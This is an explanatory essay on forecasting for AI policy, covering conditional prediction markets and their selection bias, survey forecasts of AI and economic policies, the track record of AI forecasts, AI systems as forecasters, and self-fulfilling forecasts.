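In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both coin markets give badly biased prices, but argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives, and then somebody decides. An organisation can avoid that sequence by announcing when it will decide and using the prices from just before then. If it does not know when it will want to decide, it can open a new market at each opportunity, with "wait" as one of the options. People who know what the decision-makers know should also be free to trade, so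 that the prices include their information. In the treaty example, traders would then already know whether the world was alarming, and their prices would show that the treaty halves the harm.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* considers how often the bias would reverse a market's advice. In an example constructed as a worst case, a board knows exactly what the company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range of possible values. Based on what the traders know, dismissal is the better choice, but the conditional prices favour keeping the chief executive. Hanson found such reversals rare when the two values were related in other ways. This is somewhat reassuring for companies, but AI policy may be closer to the worst case because governments often act on alarming information that traders do not have.

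Hanson also suggests that an organisation randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. A reader asked whether the market would then need to treat the random rejections separately. Judging by the treaty figures, it would. If a lottery cancelled one treaty in twenty, the overall chance of harm without a treaty would rise only from 19.1% to 19.6%, because most cases without a treaty would still be calm worlds where governments never wanted one. The treaty would still look harmful, since harm would follow 21% of the treaties that went ahead. But harm would follow 42% of the treaties cancelled by lottery, and comparing these two groups shows the treaty's true effect in the worlds where governments want to sign.

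Dynomight asked Hanson whether market prices converge on the causal probability. Hanson answered that they converge on the most profitable estimate, and that decision-makers should use that estimate. But in the treaty example, the most profitable estimate of harm given a treaty is 21%, which leads to the wrong decision. Hanson's answer holds only if the organisation has removed the bias by the methods above.

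Those methods suit a foundation choosing between two research grants on a fixed day, but they suit an AI treaty much less well, because negotiations take years, several governments decide at different times, and officials could hardly trade on classified intelligence. Dynomight would like to see more conditional markets, as one piece of evidence for a decision-maker to treat sceptically, and for a treaty they can offer little more than that.

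### Adoption, enforcement and survival

A campaigner can only make governments more likely to sign the treaty, so the value of campaigning depends on how much it raises that chance as well as on the treaty's effect. If the treaty would lower the chance of harm by 13 percentage points, and a campaign raised the chance of signing from 30% to 32%, the campaign would lower the chance of harm by 0.02 × 13 = 0.26 points. Even this small reduction would be worth $2.6 billion if the harm would cost $1 trillion.

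This calculation assumes that the campaign works equally well in alarming and calm worlds. The campaign would be worth 0.5 points if all the extra signatures came in alarming worlds, where the treaty prevents 25 points of harm, but only 0.1 if they all came in calm worlds. A campaigner who can choose when to spend money should therefore want to know whether the campaign would persuade alarmed governments or only calm ones.

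Governments also have to enforce what they sign. Suppose the treaty prevents harm only if they enforce it, and they enforce half of the treaties they sign. The campaign is then worth 0.13 points instead of 0.26. If half of the enforced treaties also collapsed before they could prevent anything, the campaign's value would halve again, to 0.065. An unenforced treaty might do damage, such as when one state kept to it while another secretly moved ahead.

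Under these assumptions, working on enforcement could be better than working on signatures. Suppose better verification tools raised the chance of enforcement from 50% to 60%. Leaving aside the risk of collapse, the tools would lower the chance of harm by 0.30 × 0.10 × 21 = 0.63 percentage points, nearly five times as much as the campaign. The 0.30 is the chance that governments sign anyway. When they do, an enforced treaty lowers the chance of harm by 21 points rather than 13, because governments sign mostly in alarming worlds, where there is more harm to prevent. A funder would still need to compare the costs of the tools and the campaign.

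### Why the likeliest future may not deserve the most effort

An intervention may matter only in some futures, and the most likely future is not always the one where it matters most. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Congress stays deadlocked over AI and a 10% chance that a serious accident leads it to pass a law within weeks. If Congress stays deadlocked, a research group's work on that future would raise the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point. If an accident leads to a law, having a well-tested bill ready could raise the chance by 20 points. The expected gain is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points from working on the deadlocked future and 0.1 × 20 = 2 points from working on the bill.

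The bill remains the better choice as long as the chance of the accident and the hurried law is above 3.5%, since 0.035 × 20 = 0.7. The 10% forecast could therefore be nearly three times too high without changing the decision. The 20-point estimate deserves more suspicion, because it is easy to imagine having great influence in a future nobody has seen. Legislators in a hurry might ignore the bill, or another group might have a better one.

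### The AI Pathways workshop

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from advanced AI, ran a project called AI Pathways to identify the policies that would most reduce the danger from AI with harmful goals. The project brought together about 20 forecasters and specialists in AI and policy for two days. The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced and how much companies and countries cooperated. In one, society agreed to keep AI close to its present level. In another, an international body controlled a single superintelligence. The other two ended badly, one through a gradual transfer of decisions to AI and the other through a company's secret attempt to have AI improve itself.

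Experts then listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers matched the twenty or so most important ones with possible policies. Most of the resulting questions were about either how likely a policy was with and without an earlier event, such as an accident, or how likely a dangerous development was with and without a policy. On average, five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus reported the median.

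The participants were most hopeful about restricting how AI agents use APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. The restrictions would stop an agent from calling its own underlying model in ways that might let it improve itself. Participants gave a 7% chance that the United States would adopt them by 2027. They put the chance that agents would improve the software around their own models at 90% without the restrictions and 67% with them. If these estimates are causal, raising the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points would lower the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 points (0.10 × 23). Metaculus concluded that promoting the restrictions could have a large effect for anyone worried about such agents.

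But the difference of 23 points may not be due to API restrictions alone. Participants also considered export controls that would make it illegal to release the most powerful models openly. They gave a 5% chance that the United States would have both policies by 2027, and a 60% chance of self-improvement if it did. If a single person held all these views, export controls would accompany API restrictions in five cases out of seven. The chance of self-improvement with API restrictions alone would then be (7 × 67% − 5 × 60%) / 2, or about 85%. API restrictions alone would lower the chance by about 5 points rather than 23, and most of the benefit would depend on having both policies. The 85% is only an illustration, because the medians come from small groups and may not be consistent with each other. To separate the effects of the two policies, the organisers would have had to ask about each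 one with the other held fixed.

The workshop also produced evidence that governments adopt policies in response to alarm, as in the treaty example. Participants gave a 30% chance that the United States would limit computing power for training by 2025 if AI caused a moderate catastrophe first, and 10% if it did not. To count as moderate, a catastrophe only had to prompt a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If governments adopt API restrictions for similar reasons, the worlds that have them are more dangerous than average, and the restrictions would help more than the forecasts suggest. They would help less than the forecasts suggest if the governments that adopt them are also more careful in general. The published forecasts are not enough to determine which bias is larger.

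Other answers did not help readers decide what to do. Participants gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 making large training runs visible to each other. Metaculus gave no forecasts of harm with or without that treaty, so a diplomat could not tell from the 16% whether the treaty would be worth pursuing. Metaculus warned readers not to treat any of the forecasts as fully authoritative.

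### Forecasts of six economic policies

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about causes more directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, with help from the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents predicted American economic growth and the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), once assuming that the government adopted none of six policies by the end of 2026, and again assuming that it adopted exactly one of them.

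Respondents were told to ignore the political and other conditions under which each policy might pass. For example, someone who thought Congress would fund retraining only during mass unemployment was not supposed to count that unemployment against retraining. A separate question covered how likely the government was to adopt each policy.

These are the economists' median estimates of the effects in 2030, in percentage points, compared with a future in which the government adopts none of the six.

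| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on participation | Economists in favour | Chance of adoption by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers in jobs at risk from automation | +0.1 | +0.5 | 71.8% | 10% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 10% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | −2.0 | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI | +0.3 | 0 | 55.8% | 15% |
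| Tax on heavy electricity use by AI | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 6.6% |
| Guaranteed government job | 0 | +1.0 | 13.7% | 0.8% |

An advocate can use these figures to estimate what a campaign would achieve. Raising the chance of the retraining programme from 10% to 20% would add 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 points to expected participation. The same increase for the job guarantee would add twice as much but would probably be far harder to achieve, since economists put its chance of adoption below 1%.

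Growth and participation do not measure everything people value. The job guarantee would raise participation most, yet only 13.7% of economists supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. Many economists expected it to create unproductive work. A basic income would lower participation, but some people would stop working because they preferred to look after children or retire early. Whether that counts as a loss depends on the values in the formula.

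AI experts and superforecasters also disagreed about the effects. The experts thought the Manhattan Project would add 0.5 percentage points to annual growth, while the superforecasters expected only 0.1. A campaign that raised its chance of adoption by 10 points would therefore add 0.05 points to expected growth by the experts' estimate and 0.01 by the superforecasters'. The two groups also disagreed about the chance of adoption, which the experts put at 20% and the superforecasters at 5%.

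Respondents answered the policy questions a second time assuming rapid AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Under that assumption, economists expected the job guarantee to raise participation by 2 points instead of 1. This second estimate may be more useful, because many respondents thought rapid progress would make governments more likely to pass such policies, and a programme that will probably pass only when machines are replacing workers needs to work under those conditions.

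Assuming rapid progress also gives a misleading answer for the Manhattan Project. Economists expected the project to add 0.3 points to growth overall but only 0.2 points under rapid progress. One of them pointed out that it would help growth by making rapid progress more likely. An estimate that assumes rapid progress leaves out that benefit, just as comparing only futures without a race would hide the effect of a treaty that prevents races. Karger and colleagues also asked how the project would change the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and an analyst would need those answers to calculate its full effect.

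The survey has weaknesses that careful wording could not remove. The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, but only 147 finished and 121 met the criteria for the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave some answers more weight to correct for this. The zeros in the table can also hide disagreement. The median for better unemployment insurance was zero, but some economists thought it would keep people in the labour force, while others thought it would encourage them to stay out of work for longer.

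Evidence from past programmes can narrow such disagreements. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive of an American scheme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The study compared workers who just qualified for the scheme with similar workers who just missed out. The help shortened unemployment by an average of nearly four months and raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000. This is good evidence that the scheme caused the improvement, but it comes from an economy in which displaced workers could find other jobs. Several economists in the survey doubted that retraining or insurance could keep up if AI took over work faster than people could learn new skills, and no past programme has operated under those conditions.

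## How accurate forecasts of AI have been

Nobody can check that survey's estimates for 2030 yet, but the dates for many older AI forecasts have passed. Since 2022, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. There is much less evidence on how well they predict AI's effects on jobs or the laws governments will pass, although AI governance depends more on these than on how fast AI improves.

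### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters or specialists in a relevant field. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about the next few years and others about 2100. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether good short-term forecasters held particular views about long-term dangers.

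By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The institute scored the forecasts on them that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
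| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' median date for olympiad gold was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

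Events with a 20% chance happen quite often, so no single row proves much, but the four together are stronger evidence of error. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But the same improvements in language models contributed to all four. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the lowest figure in the column, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The table is therefore better evidence of one large mistake about the pace of AI than of four separate ones.

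Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture.

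Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individuals did not beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat extending the trend either.

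Superforecasters in the tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, while experts put it at 3%. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so a policymaker can't choose between the two figures by checking who did better on the first 38 questions. A stronger correlation might appear with more questions, especially about AI, but forecasting a test score three years ahead may take different skills from forecasting a catastrophe 78 years ahead.

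### A panel that answers every month

In a later project, the institute asks the same people new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, respondents give their median, 25th percentile and 75th percentile forecasts, then explain their reasoning. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

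One of the panel's most prominent results came from a confusing question. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match to what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

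The share of votes a respondent predicts for an outcome can differ from the probability they assign to it. For example, if a respondent thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, the expected share is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%. Another respondent might be certain that progress will be moderate, but still predict 23% for "rapid" because they expect some panellists to overestimate progress.

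After readers pointed this out, the institute changed its text in late 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This did not fix the data, because some respondents had probably given the probability of that scenario instead, as at least one superforecaster admitted doing. The institute chose the odd wording so that the forecasts could be scored by counting the panel's votes in 2030, even if people never agree on whether progress was "rapid".

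AI overtook some of the panel's other forecasts almost at once. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than forecast. That score came from a set of only 15 problems, so each one was worth almost 7 points.

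In the eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the panel raised its forecast of how much AI would matter by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results on a ten-point scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who had also answered about nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups.

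The experts also gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI existed. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times what the people would cost. If AGI does arrive this century, the experts gave a 50% chance that it comes before 2050 and a 75% chance that it comes before 2065. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't arrive this century, those figures fall to 40% and 60%, which puts the date with an even chance at around 2057.

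The experts' short-term forecasts again looked too low. In one question, they forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

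AI progress surprised forecasters most in mathematics. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important in the field, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

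The panel's error was about timing, since giving 60% to an event that then happens is not an obvious mistake. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would imply only about a 6% chance of success in the first year (0.94^15 is roughly 0.4). The first-year chance would be even lower if the experts expected AI to do better later. A quarter of them had put the chance by 2040 below 30%, which implies about 2% a year or less.

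### Whether the error runs one way

Other groups forecast the same milestone less accurately. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the institute's panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with events.

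| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| AI researchers | AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
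| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Todd | Leading AI companies reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Possibly too high |
| Company leaders | Various developments within six months | Most took between six and 18 months |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, because events moved at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. It has since revised its dates more than once.

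This ranking is less reliable than the tournament's scores. Todd chose which forecasts to include, and the groups did not all answer the same questions. A period of unusually fast progress also makes anyone who habitually predicts fast progress look like a better forecaster than they are. Over 18 months, it is hard to tell such a person from someone who understands why AI is improving.

Todd's account of his own mistakes is more informative. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low test scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, the rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as the rise from 10% to 20%, so a gain of 2 points near the bottom can be a sign of much larger gains to come.

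Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) gives two explanations for the wider pattern. Some forecasting researchers think it was bad luck. AI's abilities tend to improve together, so one wrong guess about the overall pace makes many forecasts wrong at once, and future forecasts could err in either direction. Others suspect the problem is the method. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for the current case. That may work badly for AI, where people have done well by reasoning from a big idea, such as that more computing power reliably produces better models.

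Bad luck could explain the misses in the 2022 tournament, but it is harder to believe as an explanation for the later ones. Forecasters who had learned from the earlier misses should not have kept missing in the same direction. Yet the panel underestimated AI's performance on the programming test in late 2025, after forecasters had seen three years of rapid progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

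Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, mostly early in AI careers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research. They underestimated AI on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% achieved) but overestimated it on a test of fixing software faults (88% forecast, 80.9% achieved).

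Adding a fixed correction to every forecast of AI's abilities would be wrong. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so expecting fast progress did not by itself make forecasts accurate.

### Adoption, jobs and regulation

A legislator deciding whether to pay for retraining needs to know how many people will lose their jobs, and can't learn that from an AI system's test scores. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania similarly distinguishes AI's improvement from its economic effects. He accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are.

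Forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly customers would pay for AI. The respondents in Epoch AI's analysis expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion, as the more optimistic respondents might have done, would still have given only $19.2 billion. Use at work also grew faster than expected. Most of the expert panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual share at 5.7%.

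The same respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. This matters for governance because forecasters who expect voters to be alarmed will also expect politicians to act.

Respondents also misjudged companies' incentives. Many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on the cybersecurity test because the scores would attract scrutiny, but the companies published them. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, but OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI thinks the main reason for this second error was technical, since respondents doubted that models could give much help to people without expert training.

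The clearest resolved forecast about jobs was too pessimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and their number is likely to grow, according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). Hinton explained in a June 2026 interview that he had based his idea of the profession on a former student who read scans but never talked to patients. He had also overlooked that demand for scans rises as they become cheaper. For example, if AI lets each radiologist read twice as many scans, and doctors respond by ordering 2.2 times as many, hospitals need 10% more radiologists.

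Hinton was partly right about the technology, since American regulators have approved about 100 AI systems for reading scans. A forecast of job losses can therefore be wrong even when the forecast of AI's abilities behind it is roughly right. One mistaken forecast cannot support Townhall's conclusion that politicians should be slow to regulate AI, because if experts are bad at predicting AI's effects, they may also underestimate the next harm.

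Todd says that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on overall employment or economic output by now, and that none have appeared. This was an easy success, because anyone who always predicted no change would also have been right. Most of the panel's employment forecasts can't be checked yet. For example, the median expert expects people with up to a year of experience to remain at around 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies until 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023.

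Forecasts of AI regulation have almost no track record. The scored questions in the 2022 tournament covered AI's progress but not laws about it, and the survey that Epoch AI examined had no questions about regulation. Participants in the AI Pathways workshop thought it unlikely that the United States would limit computing power for training by 2025, even after a moderate catastrophe. It set no such limit, but nearly everyone expected that, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts are. *AI 2027*'s mistake about China's AI companies is also weak evidence, because it was one detail in a long story.

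Better evidence is due at the end of December 2026, the deadline for the six economic policies in Karger and colleagues' survey, but one year of results will still be weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts were. The economists' median estimates of each policy's chance of adoption ranged from 0.4% to 15%. If the six were independent, there would be a 64% chance that the government adopted none of them. That outcome would therefore fit the economists' forecasts, but it would fit a forecast that all six were impossible even better.

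### Why long-range forecasts are hard to test

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* identifies this as a common obstacle in studies of past predictions. For example, the forecast "AI will transform the economy by 2040" could count as true or false depending on what a reader means by "transform".

Even a precisely worded forecast may be impossible to score, because, as Open Philanthropy points out, an agency may stop measuring the quantity before the forecast comes due. In AI, this can happen within months. One question in the survey of 2025 forecasts was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, meaning AI's ability to change people's minds. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question could not be answered.

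One-off events are a deeper problem, because a forecaster can be tested on them only once. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would then give the superforecasters a 52% chance of having the better estimate. Forecasters can say for decades that a disaster is very unlikely without anyone learning much about whether they are right.

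Researchers outside AI have found ways to collect more results to check forecasts against. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) used research that began in 1988 and was extended in 1997. Forecasters predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change, up to 25 years ahead. One study could produce many outcomes because there are many countries and borders.

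*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* discusses scores that measure how well people told future events from non-events. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a randomly chosen event that happened a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 even at 25 years, while people with more general knowledge scored 0.89. The specialists' advantage grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. Borders were harder to forecast, with scores of 0.86 at five years and at least 0.75 over longer periods.

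These results are impressive but may not carry over to AI. The questions were about things that change slowly, and *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that they were easier than the faster-moving questions in other tournaments. The score also ignores calibration. Someone who gave a 2% chance to every country that went on to build a bomb and 1% to every other country would score a perfect 1, while badly underestimating the danger. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs to know how large the risk is, as well as how it ranks against other risks.

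Accuracy falls faster on ordinary political questions. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't about as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Their skill let them forecast about eight months further ahead with similar accuracy, which is useful for following a bill through a legislature but not for predicting what the law will have done by 2040.

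### AI systems as forecasters

AI may soon produce most forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, was still less accurate than superforecasters. The model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

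By July 2026 the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and the best AI systems. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time on questions from prediction platforms. Those questions often concern one-off events, where looking up data quickly helps an AI less.

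The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objects to this in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* and wants a direct contest. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so Hatch has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute itself lists the 2024 baseline among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

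The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, provides more direct evidence. On September 5, 2026, an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, as Hindustan Times reported. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Still, AI improved faster than forecasters expected here too. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Around the same time, the median superforecaster on the institute's panel expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) adds that many respondents thought such a win would mean little, because the test has many questions on topics like weather and financial data. AI has matched the baseline but not clearly beaten it, so those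 dates could still prove right.

The immediate benefit of AI forecasting for policymakers is lower cost. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. One question in the Metaculus Cup was whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre construction. Mantic, a British start-up, gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. An official could use an AI forecasting system to follow hundreds of bills at once.

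Predicting what a bill would do is harder. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers think the systems have improved since then but still trail the best superforecasters on such questions. The Metaculus Cup runs for only four months, so it cannot show how well AI forecasts a law's effects over several years.

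A good conditional forecast would still not show the effect of a policy, as the treaty example showed. AI could help by making many conditional forecasts and combining them. Ten true-or-false background facts have 1,024 possible combinations, far more than a human team would work through. For each one, an AI could estimate the harm with and without a treaty. As with human forecasts, this works only if no important fact is missing from the list. At least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

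AI is also not clearly better than people at forecasting AI. Leading forecasters, both AI and human, gave the 5% chance that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved in 2026. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing a system to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the system raises all its estimates without working out what would follow from that progress.

The institute is using Freeciv, a free computer game in which players build civilisations, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times to measure the decision's effect, then compare it with an AI's forecast. Governments cannot replay history, but the game could at least show whether an AI that predicts outcomes well can also identify their causes.

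## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A forecast of how AI will score on a mathematics test usually won't affect the score, but a forecast about treaties, regulation or races between laboratories might affect the outcome, because the people who decide these things may read it and act on it. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance of what it predicts.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) defines such a prophecy as, roughly, "a prediction that brings about its own truth". The sociologist Robert Merton made the idea famous in 1948 with the story of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour of its failure and withdraw their money. A self-defeating forecast, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy", makes the event less likely.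 *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives everyday examples of both. A video site that predicts you will like a video displays it prominently, so you are more likely to watch it. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, which makes the traffic heavier.

### Whether a public forecast can be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that authoritative economic forecasts were bound to fail because people would react to them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such forecasts can come true even when people react. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that there is always some figure that will come true if announced, as long as people's response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

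Suppose an agency announces a chance f of a serious AI accident next year. A more alarming announcement makes laboratories more careful, so the true chance is 0.4 − 0.5f. If the agency announces 40%, the true chance falls to 20%. If it announces 20%, laboratories relax and the true chance is 30%. Only one figure is still correct after publication:

f = 0.4 − 0.5f, so f = 0.4 / 1.5, or about 27%.

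The general argument can be shown on a graph, with the announced chance along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The response curve starts on or above the diagonal because the resulting chance cannot be below 0%, and it ends on or below the diagonal because the resulting chance cannot be above 100%. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

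Finding that point can be harder than proving it exists. If the agency kept replacing its forecast with the latest true chance, it would announce 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, getting closer to the correct figure each time. This works because each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the risk by only half a point. If laboratories reacted three times as strongly, so that the true chance was 0.8 − 1.5f, the correct figure would be 32%, but the agency's forecasts would move further from it, going from 40% to 20%, 50%, 5% and 72.5%. Perdomo and colleagues proved a related result in 2020, when they founded the study of "performative prediction", in which a machine-learning model's predictions alter the data it later learns from. For suitable measures of error, repeated retraining settles down if the data are not too sensitive to changes in the model.

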